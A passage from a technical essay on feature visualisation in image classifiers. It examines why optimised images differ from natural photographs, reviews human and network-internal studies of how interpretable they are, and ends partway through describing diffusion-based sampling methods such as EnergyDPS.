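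Zhou and colleagues prove a bound that works for any fraction α of the radius between 0 and 1:

P(length ≤ α√d) ≤ exp(−(1 − α²)² d/4)

With α = ½, the right-hand side is exp(−9d/64).

| Dimensions | Usual length of a sample | Chance of a sample within half that length of the mode |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | at most 25% |
| 100 | 10 | at most 8 in 10 million |
| 10,000 | 100 | at most e^(−1,406) |
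| 150,528 (a 224 × 224 colour image) | 388 | at most e^(−21,168) |

The exact chance is lower than this bound, at about 1% in 10 dimensions and about 1 in 10¹⁵ in 100 dimensions. With as many dimensions as a 224 × 224 colour image, the same formula gives a chance of at most 3 in 10 million that a sample is shorter than 99% of the usual length.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but no sample resembles it because every sample contains static.

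Zhou and colleagues also explain that a viewer should prefer images from a region that holds nearly all the probability because averages over such a region are close to averages over the whole distribution. If the region holds 99% of the probability, the share of images with some yes-or-no property, such as containing an animal, differs by at most two percentage points. A mode gives no such guarantee. In the Gaussian example, the mode is shorter than half of √d, which is true of practically no sample.

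### Imperfect searches and restarts

Real searches rarely reach the exact mode, and different starting noise gives different results. Zhou and colleagues show that small errors of this kind can't supply the variation missing from the mode.

Suppose a search ends within a distance r of the mode in at least 95% of runs, but images from the distribution we want to represent almost never lie that close. The two probabilities of being within r of the mode then differ by at least about 0.95, so the total variation distance between that distribution and the search's results is also at least about 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.

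For the Gaussian with 150,528 dimensions, r can be as large as 194, half the usual length of a sample. A search could end half a standard deviation from the mode in every colour value of every pixel and still be in a region where samples almost never fall.

The proof covers one mode, but restarting the optimisation from different images may find several. Even if p were a mixture of a million such Gaussians with well-separated centres, and restarts found every peak, the same bound shows that the neighbourhoods of all the peaks together would hold at most a million times e^(−21,168) of the probability, which is still negligible. Different starting images can reveal different kinds of object that activate a unit, such as red and green peppers, but each result is a peak and lacks the variation around it.

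According to Zhou and colleagues, the errors would have to be about as large as √d to reach typical samples, and a search with errors that large would resemble a sampler. The errors would also need the right structure. For a standard Gaussian, adding independent standard normal noise to each coordinate of the mode gives an exact sample. But photographs differ in objects, textures and lighting, so adding pixel noise to an optimised image only makes it grainy.

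### A linear unit in 10,000 dimensions

A simple unit shows what the mode leaves out. Let p be the standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions, and let s(x) = w·x, where w is a pattern of length 1. The score measures how much of the pattern the image contains. For β = 5, the logarithm of the tilted density is, apart from constants,

−½|x|² + 5w·x = −½|x − 5w|² + 12.5

The tilted distribution is therefore the same Gaussian with its centre moved to 5w, so its samples are ordinary samples from p with 5w added.

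| | Mode of the tilted distribution | Sample from the tilted distribution | Sample from p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 | about 100 | about 100 |
| Score | 5 | 5, give or take 1 | 0, give or take 1 |
| Distance from the mode 5w | 0 | about 100 | about 100 |

The mode and the tilted samples activate the unit about equally, but they look very different. The mode contains only the pattern w, whereas in a sample w accounts for about 0.25% of the squared length, and the rest is the variation that any image from p has.

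In this example, multiplying the whole objective by k puts the samples about 100/√k from the mode. At k = 100 they have lost nine-tenths of their variation, and at k = 10,000 they are only about 1 away. Their average score is 5 at every k.

### Distortion or useful isolation?

The mode misleads a viewer who wants to know what images that activate the unit look like. It shows a clean pattern on a blank background, but no image from p looks like that. Someone who had seen only the mode might fail to recognise the pattern in a real image. If w covers all 10,000 pixels evenly, it changes each one by only 0.05, while ordinary variation has a standard deviation of 1.

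With the same numbers, the mode is the better choice if the viewer wants to know what raises the score. The pattern changes each pixel by 0.05, so a single sample would hardly reveal it. Averaging samples would eventually reveal it by cancelling out their random variation, but it takes about 400 samples before the remaining variation is no larger than the pattern. The average approaches 5w, which is the mode, so for this unit a single optimised image shows what hundreds of samples have in common.

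Erhan and colleagues likewise thought that optimised images of parts might represent a unit more accurately than realistic samples do. Zhou and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a preference for natural images may hide evidence that the model relies on but that doesn't look natural.

However, this defence of the mode relies on two convenient features of the example. One is that the coordinates of p are independent. In photographs, some things tend to occur together, and a good model of p includes these associations. Suppose the amounts of tennis ball and tennis court in an image are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. A unit responds only to the ball. With β = 5, the mode has 5 units of ball and 4 of court. The random variation is gone but the court remains, so a viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to the court as well. A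 perfect model of natural images would therefore cause the same difficulty as the image generator that might add grass around a lawn mower.

The other convenient feature is that the score is linear. Consider instead

s(x) = (w·x)²

This unit responds equally to the pattern and to its negative, in which light and dark are swapped. A unit that detects stripes, wherever the light and dark ones fall, might behave in a similar way. Let t = w·x be the amount of the pattern. With β = 0.4, the tilted density of t is proportional to

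exp(−½t² + 0.4t²) = exp(−0.1t²)

This is a normal distribution with a variance of 5, so its samples have an average score of 5, compared with 1 under p. But its mode is still t = 0, a blank image that has a score of 0 and doesn't activate the unit.

A researcher who got a blank image would give the score more weight. Once β exceeds 0.5, the objective rises without limit as t grows, and the search continues until the pixels reach their extremes. Except when β is exactly 0.5, the search therefore gives either a blank image or an extreme one, even though samples with ordinary amounts of the pattern activate the unit well. The mode doesn't isolate the feature for a unit like this, because the unit responds to the size of a variation that the mode removes.

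### High-density images in models of photographs

A Gaussian makes the pixels independent, unlike those of a photograph. If photographs varied in only a few ways, the distribution would have fewer effective dimensions and its mode might be less unusual. We can't examine p directly, but some image generators let us estimate the density of any image, though the one that Nguyen and colleagues used does not.

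Nalisnick and colleagues describe two results from their earlier work with such models. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, gave an all-black image a higher density than any other image they tested, yet they never saw it generate one. Another model, Glow, was trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of subjects such as frogs, horses and ships. It gave photographs of house numbers a higher density than its own training images, but its samples never looked like house numbers.

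Nalisnick and colleagues conjecture that this happens for the same reason as in the Gaussian. Their test, based on this idea, compares the average −log density of a batch of images with the average for the training images, and rejects the batch if the difference is large in either direction. An older kind of test, which rejects only low densities, would accept the all-black image.

The new test detected the unfamiliar images in several difficult cases, but its results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between types of model. Nalisnick and colleagues also mention that Choi and colleagues had considered the same explanation and judged that it wasn't crucial. So the models clearly give some images a high density without ever generating them, but it's less clear that the geometry of high dimensions is the whole reason.

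The most direct evidence comes from Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, who deliberately searched for high-density images. While a diffusion model removes noise, the usual random sampler also adds a little fresh noise at each step. Their method changes the last part of this process:

1. Generate an image in the usual way up to a chosen point.
2. From there on, continue with the same steps but add no fresh noise.

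If the data were Gaussian, this method would find almost exactly the most probable finished image, given the noisy one at the chosen point. Photographs aren't Gaussian, but the method still finds images with far higher densities than ordinary samples. In a test on CIFAR-10, Karczewski and colleagues compared its results with 512 ordinary samples that started from the same noisy image. They repeated this at several noise levels, and no ordinary sample had a higher density.

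The images depended on when fresh noise stopped being added. Stopping early, while the image was still mostly noise, tended to give blank images. Stopping midway gave cartoon-like images, although the datasets contained no cartoons, and stopping late gave blurry ones. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a latent diffusion model, also produced cartoon-like and blurry images, even though every prompt began with "A photo of".

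The table gives the average of −log₂ density per colour value, so lower numbers mean higher densities. The numbers can be negative because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. For each model, the last column shows the setting that gave the highest density.

| Training images | Ordinary samples | High-density images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 pixels | 4.23 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 3.16 | −2.74 |
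| Faces, 256 × 256 | 1.01 | −4.01 |
| Churches, 256 × 256 | 0.77 | −1.15 |

For the faces, the gap is 5.02 bits per colour value. An image has 196,608 colour values, so the total gap is nearly a million bits, which makes the density about 10²⁹⁷⁰⁰⁰ times as high. The sampler still never produces such images in practice.

Karczewski and colleagues then blurred real photographs of faces. Blurring always raised the density, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across 1,344 images with different amounts of blur, images with smaller PNG files had higher estimated densities, with a correlation of 97%. The correlation is partly due to the range of images, from sharp to extremely blurred, so file size may predict density less closely among ordinary photographs.

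One explanation for this pattern is the number of ways an image can vary locally. A detailed picture of grass is one of an enormous number of similar pictures with the blades in slightly different places, and the probability is divided among them. A flat green area has far fewer variants, so each can have a higher probability density.

These results suggest that, even with a very good model of photographs, activation maximisation would produce plain surfaces and simplified shapes away from the features that activate the unit. Extra detail there would lower the image's probability density without raising the activation. The image might be easy to recognise, as cartoons often are, and still be unlike any photograph. Smoothness in an optimised image is therefore not always caused by a crude regulariser, because a perfect one could also produce it.

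This evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Karczewski and colleagues derived an equation that follows the exact mode, but it requires the mode to move smoothly as the noise decreases, which doesn't always happen. For a 256 × 256 image, each step would also take roughly 400,000 times as much computation as an ordinary evaluation of the model. Their images therefore have very high densities but aren't known to be modes. These densities are also the trained models' estimates, not the values of p itself, and a model may be least reliable for images unlike its training data. Finally, their search didn't include a unit's score.

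### The mode depends on the coordinates

Density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on how we measure volume. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that density values therefore carry less information than people had assumed, even when the model is perfect. They write about detecting unusual inputs, but the point applies equally to searching for the image with the highest density.

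Suppose the logarithm of a pixel's light intensity is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The density of the logarithm is highest at 0, which is an intensity of 1, but the density of the intensity itself is highest at 0.37. The pixel and all its probabilities are the same in both cases. If every pixel in an image behaved like this independently, the most probable image would be 2.7 times as bright when described by log intensity as when described by intensity.

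Even with perfect knowledge of p, the single best image for a unit depends on the choice of coordinates. This choice arises in practice because image files usually store brightness on a compressed scale rather than as physical light intensity. Changing to Fourier coordinates doesn't move the mode, because it scales volume by the same factor everywhere.

Probability density depends on the coordinates used to describe images, but the probability that an image falls within a given set does not, and neither does the tilted distribution. This favours samples over modes, but it also weakens any account of typicality that relies on density, including the entropy-based definition that Nalisnick and colleagues use. The Gaussian example changes if we describe a sample by its distance from the centre and its direction. In 10,000 dimensions, the density of the distance peaks at almost exactly 100, where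 the samples are. The blank image is the mode only in pixel coordinates, though most searches define their penalties in those coordinates.

### Is a single photograph any more typical?

On the loose definition that Zhou and colleagues use, a typical region may contain the mode. The smallest such region always does, because fitting a given amount of probability into the least volume requires taking the densest points first. For the Gaussian, this region is a ball centred on the mode. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that the entropy-based typical set is not the smallest region of high probability, so it can leave out the mode.

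The theorem about the neighbourhood of the mode holds under either definition, but it doesn't by itself show that the mode is atypical, because in high dimensions there is very little probability near any single point. In the linear example, the mode is about 100 away from a typical tilted sample, while two typical samples are about 141 away from each other. The neighbourhood of a typical sample therefore contains even less probability than the neighbourhood of the mode. Measured pixel by pixel, the mode is the image closest on average to all the others.

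KL divergence doesn't distinguish the highest-scoring photograph from an image of noise either, because it is infinite for any single image.

The mode lacks a property that nearly all samples share. In the linear example, this property is a length close to 100, whereas the mode has a length of 5. Two samples differ more from each other than either does from the mode, but only in the ways that samples usually differ. The blurry and cartoon-like images suggest that the amount of fine detail may play a similar role in photographs.

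A claim that an optimised image is atypical should say which property is unusual and how that property varies among natural images. It also matters whether the property affects the viewer's conclusion. Missing texture may be harmless in an image meant to show that a unit detects wheels, but not if the question is whether the unit detects texture.

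## Do optimised images show how a unit responds to natural images?

An optimised image may look unlike any photograph and still be a good guide to how a unit responds to photographs. Some researchers have tested this by asking people to predict a unit's responses after looking at images optimised for it. Others have compared how a network processes optimised images and photographs internally.

### The argument from causes

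The main argument for optimised images is that they can separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. Olah and colleagues (2017) wrote that optimisation "isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations". In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) give the example of dog eyes, which nearly always appear with dog faces in photographs. Top-scoring photographs may therefore not show whether a unit responds to the eye alone or to the whole face. An image optimised from noise should include a face only if the face raises the score.

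Optimised images are best at isolating what causes a unit to respond when the regulariser ignores which things tend to occur together. For the unit that responds only to tennis balls, a perfect model of natural images put some court into the optimised image as well, whereas a penalty that treated ball and court as independent would have left the court out. A more natural prior can therefore make it harder to tell from an optimised image what causes the response.

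A feature can also supply most of an optimised image's score but hardly change a photograph's, as the difference between the two neighbouring pixels did in the earlier example. The optimised image correctly shows that the unit responds to this difference, but that does little to explain why one photograph scores higher than another.

People who understand what makes a unit respond to photographs should be able to predict its response to new ones. The experiments test this ability.

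### Which photograph activates the unit more?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants pairs of photographs, one from among those that activated a channel of GoogLeNet most and one from among those that activated it least. Participants had to choose the one that activated the channel more.

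Participants usually had nine reference images with very high activation and nine with very low activation to help them answer. These were either ImageNet photographs or images optimised with Olah and colleagues' method. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Participants | Reference images | Correct with optimised images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nine high, nine low | 82% | 92% |
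| 23 | Nine high, nine low | 72% | 91% |
| 23 | One high | 64% | 73% |

Without reference images, the first group did little better than chance. Optimised images clearly helped, but photographs helped more. With photographs, participants were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't, and choosing channels whose optimised images looked easy to interpret made no significant difference.

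The test might seem to unfairly favour photographs, because participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want explanations of how a network handles natural images, so the test should use natural images.

However, a correct answer doesn't show that the participant knew what made the unit respond. Suppose a unit responds to tennis balls and all nine reference photographs also show a court. A participant could choose the photograph with a court and be right nearly every time without learning that the ball was responsible. Photographs may have done so well partly because they also show things that accompany the cause, which participants can often use to predict the response.

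### Which part of the photograph matters?

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the claim about causes more directly. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel of GoogLeNet and made two copies, each with a plain 90 × 90 pixel square covering part of the scene. In one copy they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

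Both copies show the same scene, so recognising the scene is not enough to choose between them. Someone who knows that the unit responds to the dog's head should choose the copy where the head is still visible.

The experiments involved 323 crowd workers, and the main results come from 50 people in each of five groups. People without reference images were right 60% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw nine optimised images (the abstract gives 68%). The other three groups scored between 66% and 67%. One saw photographs, one saw a mixture of photographs and optimised images, and one saw photographs that were blurred except for the most important patch.

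Only the group without references differed significantly from the rest. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the workers' low scores.

Simple rules that ignore the unit also did fairly well. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area. Optimised images therefore raised accuracy by only about four percentage points over these rules.

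The experiment found no evidence that optimised images reveal causes better than photographs do. It could have missed a small advantage, because the margins of error (two standard errors) were 3 to 5 points. The task may also be too crude to reveal a larger one. The blurred photographs pointed directly to the patch that mattered, yet they helped no more than ordinary photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues add that a square of fixed size can't always cover exactly the part that drives the unit.

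Photographs lost the lead they had in the earlier task. Some of that lead may have come from scenery, which no longer helps when both copies show the same scene. The two tasks differ in other ways, so this is only a possible explanation, but it fits the argument that photographs mix the features that cause a unit's response with features that often appear alongside them. However, optimised images are supposed to avoid this mixture, and they did no better.

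### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

GoogLeNet was already old when these studies appeared. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task with two different photographs on nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some networks had been trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, others on 400 million images. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

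With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Optimised images helped less in every network where the study tested them. (It did not test them for vision transformers, which had no generally accepted method for optimising images. Zimmermann and colleagues rejected a published method because they found one of its steps hard to justify.) Optimised images from an adversarially trained network helped substantially more than those from its ordinary counterpart, but still far less than photographs. Neither larger networks nor larger datasets made units easier to predict.

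Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have less helpful optimised images. The method may be partly responsible, because researchers had chosen most of its settings by looking at results for GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of a term that keeps the nine images different from one another, but they couldn't revisit every setting.

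In a slightly harder version of the task, accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with optimised images. The easy version used the photographs that activated a unit most and least in all of ImageNet, while the harder one used photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Both versions used the same kind of reference images.

In a dataset of 1.3 million photographs, one at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than all but about 13,000 others. So the optimised images were of almost no help even for photographs with unusually high activations.

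This supports Zhou and colleagues' concern that people who see only extreme examples miss what a unit does at lower activation levels, as with the tennis courts in their example. But the top-scoring photographs also became much less useful, so optimisation isn't the only problem. Perhaps these units respond to other things at lower levels. Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the highest activations formed a separate group, which would have made the harder task unfair, but found that activations tapered off smoothly.

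The 2023 study estimated that testing people on the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet alone would take over 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore introduced an automatic measure of how interpretable a unit is, which correlates well with people's results. Researchers can use it to survey whole networks, but agreement with people on one kind of task doesn't show that it measures understanding in general.

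### What caused the poor results?

These experiments tested finished images, so they can't separate typical-set mismatch from regularisation artefacts. Researchers could separate the two by comparing an optimised image, which is the mode of a distribution, with a random sample from that distribution. The regulariser would be the same for both, so any difference in people's accuracy would come from using the mode instead of a random sample.

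Some of the difficulty may come from unfamiliarity rather than from either bias, since people have seen photographs all their lives but have rarely or never seen optimised images. Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants found the optimised images exhausting to understand. In the study with covered squares, people who saw only optimised images agreed relatively little with one another.

The results from Borowski, Zimmermann and their colleagues also apply to an older method, the 2017 approach of Olah and colleagues. MACO and VITAL have since done better than that approach in similar tests with covered photographs. Their results suggest that better optimised images are possible, but not that such images are better guides than photographs.

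All three studies by the Borowski and Zimmermann groups also tested single channels, which often respond to several unrelated things. The responses of sparse-autoencoder features might be easier to predict from any kind of image, if each feature represents one concept.

Research on sparse autoencoder features often examines whether a feature affects the model's behaviour, whereas the experiments with people concerned only what makes a unit respond. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that explanations should be testable in controlled experiments and allow precise changes to a model's behaviour. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that coherent top-scoring images may not establish whether a feature influences that behaviour. An optimised image could show exactly what activates a feature even if the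 feature has no effect on the rest of the model.

### Does the network process both kinds of image alike?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked inside the network instead of testing people. They optimised images for GoogLeNet's output classes, again with the 2017 method. They chose output classes because it is clear what each of these units should detect.

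They reasoned that if an optimised image of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units across the network's layers as photographs of cats do. They recorded the activations in each layer and compared pairs of images using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if ranking the units by activation gives the same order for both images, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

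Two photographs of any kind may have something in common, so they rescaled the result for each layer:

similarity = (r_opt − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_opt is the average correlation between an optimised image and photographs of its class, r_same is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, and r_diff is the average correlation between photographs of different classes. For example, if r_opt is 0.35, r_same is 0.5 and r_diff is 0.3, the similarity is 0.05/0.2, or 0.25. A similarity of 1 means that an optimised image of a cat is as close to a photograph of a cat as another cat photograph is, while 0 means that it is no closer than a photograph of a pizza.

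The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Some rise near the end is expected, because the search selects images for their score in the last layer.

This is strong evidence that the optimised images reach a high class score through different processing in the network than photographs do. Differences in colour or texture could explain low similarity in the earliest layers, but similarity was also low in middle layers, where Olah and colleagues had described units that respond to parts of objects.

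Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion is broader than their evidence, because they measured only the output classes of one network and tested one method. Units in early layers have fewer layers before them, so there is less room for optimised and natural images to activate them through different paths in the network.

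The test also measures how naturally the network processes an image, not how much a viewer learns from it. Top-scoring photographs pass automatically because they are photographs, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. Even the ambiguous photograph of a bird on a branch would pass. Geirhos and colleagues describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a visualisation.

They also show that someone who can modify a network can make its optimised images look like almost anything while barely affecting how the network classifies photographs. They recommend using optimised images alongside photographs and other methods to explore what a unit might do, not to confirm a hypothesis.

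### Strange images with ordinary activations

Optimised images usually have far higher scores than photographs, which might explain why the network processes them differently and people find them strange. If so, asking for an ordinary score should make the images look more natural. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, provide evidence against this. Their search matches the activations of a photograph instead of maximising anything:

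1. Run a photograph through the network and record all the activations at one stage.
2. Start a new image from random noise.
3. Change its pixels by gradient descent so that its activations at that stage become as close as possible to the recorded ones.
4. Accept the image only if its activations match far better than those of two unrelated photographs would, and if the network gives it the same class as the original.

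They call the result a model metamer. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical to people, such as two mixtures of light that appear the same colour. *MAME*, a paper on finding metamers with feedback from human viewers, describes them as a widely used way to compare people with models.

A model metamer gives every unit at the chosen stage about the same score as a real photograph does, and the scores at later stages match too. No score is unusually high, and the basic search uses no regulariser.

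Participants sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories, so chance accuracy was about 6%. Twenty-two people saw metamers from five networks trained on ImageNet, and 21 saw metamers from another five trained on larger datasets. People did worse on metamers matched at later network stages, and were close to chance for the latest stages. Many of these metamers looked like noise, yet the networks classified them as accurately as the original photographs.

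Other optimisation settings changed how the metamers looked but didn't make them easy to recognise. A smoothness penalty helped somewhat, and adversarial training helped more, but the metamers from late stages were still harder to recognise than photographs.

This is probably because an enormous variety of images can produce the same activations, and few of them look like photographs. In a ResNet-50, the last stage before the class scores has 2,048 activations, while a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. The search starts from noise and nothing steers it towards photographs, so it usually ends at an image that doesn't look like one.

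These metamers look strange because matching the activations leaves so much of the image undetermined. Neither of the two biases explains them, because they are not modes of a distribution and the basic search uses no regulariser. So extreme activation is not the only thing that makes an image look strange, and lowering the target score would not by itself make an optimised image look natural.

Metamers can also produce their activations through unusual processing. Feather and colleagues note that the stages before the matched one generally respond differently to the metamer and the photograph. So extreme scores aren't necessarily the cause of the different processing that Geirhos and colleagues found, although they may well make it worse.

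A unit could respond sensibly to every photograph and still give a patch of noise the same score as one of them, so these results don't show that the units respond strangely to photographs. But people recognised a network's metamers better when other networks also recognised them. This suggests that some of what makes a metamer unrecognisable is specific to that network and not required by the task.

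### What can the highest score reveal about the others?

Geirhos and colleagues proved a limit on what even a better optimised image can guarantee. They assumed an ideal method that finds the exact images with the highest and lowest scores and reports both scores, then asked whether someone could use this information to predict the unit's score for any other image.

One safe strategy is to guess halfway between the two scores every time. If the scores range from 0 to 1, this guess is never wrong by more than 0.5. The theorem states that, for neural networks in general, no strategy can guarantee anything better. For every unit f and every strategy, there is a unit f′ with the same highest and lowest images and scores for which the prediction is wrong by at least

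(f_max − f_min) / 2

on some image. The strategy can be as clever as we like, since the two units give it exactly the same information to work with.

Consider images with a single pixel, whose brightness x runs from 0 to 1. The scores of units A and B both rise with x, from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so the images that minimise and maximise the score are the same for both units. But at x = 0.5, A scores 0.01 and B scores 0.99. A prediction based only on those images would be the same for both units, so at x = 0.5 it would be wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them.

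Knowing more about the unit helps surprisingly little. The table shows what the ideal visualisation can guarantee under different assumptions.

| What we know about the unit | Can we predict its score closely? | Can we tell whether the score is nearer the highest or the lowest? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is part of a neural network | No | No |
| Its score never falls, or never rises, as pixel values increase | No | No |
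| Its score is a convex function of the image | No | No |
| Its score changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| Its score is linear in several pixels | No | No |
| Its score is linear in one pixel | Yes | Yes |
| Its score is constant | Yes | Yes |

An optimised image described linear units well in earlier examples, but not here, because the earlier examples used a regulariser. For example, two units might score a pair of pixels as 0.9u + 0.1v and 0.1u + 0.9v. Without a penalty, both units score highest when both pixels are white and lowest when both are black, so their optimised images are the same even though the first unit depends mostly on u and the second mostly on v.

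If we subtract the pixel-norm penalty ½(u² + v²), the optimum becomes u = 0.9 and v = 0.1 for the first unit, and u = 0.1 and v = 0.9 for the second, so each image shows the unit's weights exactly. Geirhos and colleagues remark that regularisation could make linear functions predictable in this way. A regulariser can therefore add information about the unit as well as artefacts, because it stops the search from pushing every pixel to its limit. This is not guaranteed for a nonlinear unit.

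The theorem shows that another unit could have the same visualisation but behave differently, not that such a unit is likely to occur in a real network. It also measures error only on the single worst image, which may not be a photograph.

The version for trained networks is further limited because its proof relies on training data chosen for the purpose, with inputs spread evenly over all possible values. For images, such inputs would be almost entirely noise. The proof therefore doesn't show that two networks trained on photographs could have identical optimised images but respond to photographs in completely different ways.

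The theorem also does not favour top-scoring photographs over optimised images. The same kind of argument applies to photographs because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, two units can share their five or ten highest-scoring photographs and still respond differently to very similar images. In the easier experiments, people predicted activations better than chance with either kind of reference image, so real units must be more regular than the theorem requires. When the photographs were only slightly less extreme, that regularity was no longer enough for people to predict activations well from optimised images.

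## Can sampling images replace optimising one?

If a single optimised image is unrepresentative, an obvious remedy is to sample several images from a distribution tilted towards high scores. These samples would keep the variation that a mode lacks, so the typical-set mismatch would disappear. This requires a good model of natural images and a way to steer it with the unit's score.

### Adding noise to the search

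*Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) aimed for more variety than the earlier method of searching an image generator's inputs, which often ended at nearly the same image whatever its starting point. For the class "cardoon", a relative of the artichoke, the earlier method produced close-ups of one plant on a green background. The nine top-scoring training photographs looked similar, but random photographs of cardoons varied much more.

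Their new update has three parts:

x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log P(class | x)/∂x + noise

The ε₁ term makes the image more probable under p, the ε₂ term raises the classifier's confidence, and the noise has a standard deviation of ε₃. Setting ε₃ to zero gives ordinary activation maximisation. Setting ε₁ to zero as well gives the unregularised search, while keeping the ε₁ term and using a Gaussian p gives the search with a pixel-norm penalty.

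The effect of the noise can be seen with a single pixel, whose value is x. If p is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and we leave out the class term, the gradient of log p is −x. With a step size of 0.01 and no noise, x converges to 0, the mode of p. If every step also adds noise with a variance of 0.02, x keeps changing, and its variance settles at 1.005, close to p's variance of 1. The excess comes from the finite step size. The full algorithm corrects it by rejecting some steps, which Nguyen and colleagues don't do.

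Correct sampling requires noise with a variance of twice the step size. Nguyen and colleagues departed far from this rule because setting the three multipliers separately worked better in practice. In one version, which searches over the generator's codes, ε₂ is 1, which requires a noise variance of 2. But ε₃ is 10⁻⁵, so the variance is only 10⁻¹⁰. This version is therefore much closer to maximisation than to sampling, and its images had little more variety than those of the earlier method. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that a poor model of the codes limited the variety, but too little noise may also have contributed. A later version with a better model of the codes gave more varied and more realistic images.

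The update also needs the gradient of log p, although nobody can write p down. Nguyen and colleagues estimated it with a network that removes noise. If R(x) is the network's guess at the clean version of x, and the network learned from images with noise of standard deviation σ, then

∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x)/σ²

For the single pixel, with σ = 0.1, the best guess is x/1.01, so the formula gives −0.99x, close to the true gradient of −x. But the denoising network, applied directly to the pixels of photographs, modelled the images poorly, and the search moved slowly from one kind of image to another.

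### From one noise level to many

Diffusion models use the same link between denoising and probability, but at many noise levels. In training, a network sees photographs x₀ mixed with noise:

x_t = √a_t x₀ + √(1 − a_t) × noise

Here a_t is close to 1 for a nearly clean image and close to 0 for one that is nearly all noise. The network learns to estimate x₀ from x_t. To generate an image, the sampler moves part of the way towards this estimate at each step, then adds fresh noise. The early steps mostly settle the layout, and later ones fill in the detail.

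An unsteered diffusion model trained on photographs produces approximate samples from p. In *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023) steered a ready-made diffusion model towards images that should excite neurons in V4, an area of the macaque visual cortex. They guided it with the predictions of a network fitted to predict those neurons' activity. The diffusion model needs no retraining, so the same one can serve for every neuron.

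Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2024), in *DiG IN*, used guided generation to investigate image classifiers. One of their objectives was to find images on which classifiers disagree as much as possible, to reveal systematic mistakes.

### Steering with a prompt

Two methods from 2025, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, steer a text-to-image diffusion model through its prompt. In the description that Zhou and colleagues give, the search looks for the prompt c whose images have the highest average score:

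c* = argmax over c of the average of s(x) over images generated from c

DEXTER selects real words for the prompt, while DiffExplainer adjusts "soft" words, which are lists of numbers used in place of words and need not match any real word.

Each image is a random sample given the prompt, not a mode of the distribution. But the search is limited to distributions that a prompt can produce. A feature that responds to diagonal compositions, like the one Szokalski and Modrzejewski found, may be hard to describe in a prompt because the images that activate it have little else in common.

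Zhou and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If a prompt's images reach the required average score, their distribution must be further from p than the tilted distribution. The extra divergence is at least the divergence of the prompt's distribution from the tilted distribution. This is the earlier Pythagorean relation applied to a restricted set of distributions. It holds for any restriction and doesn't show how large the extra divergence is for prompts.

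In Zhou and colleagues' tests on DINOv3 features, DEXTER's best image for one wing-like feature scored only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. DiffExplainer, which uses soft prompts, reached 16.5 on the same feature, so soft prompts can activate internal features. But its images often showed different subjects from the top-scoring photographs. Zhou and colleagues think prompts suit output classes better, because a class usually already has a name.

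### How EnergyDPS works

EnergyDPS, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, leaves out the prompt and steers a diffusion model with the gradient of the unit's score. It adapts diffusion posterior sampling, a technique for reconstructing an image from noisy measurements. In the original technique, the guidance pulls the image towards agreement with the measurements. EnergyDPS pulls it towards a higher score:

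1. Start with an image x_T of pure noise.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the clean image, x̂₀, from the current noisy image x_t.
3. Take the ordinary denoising step: combine x_t and x̂₀ in fixed proportions and add fresh noise. Call the result x′.
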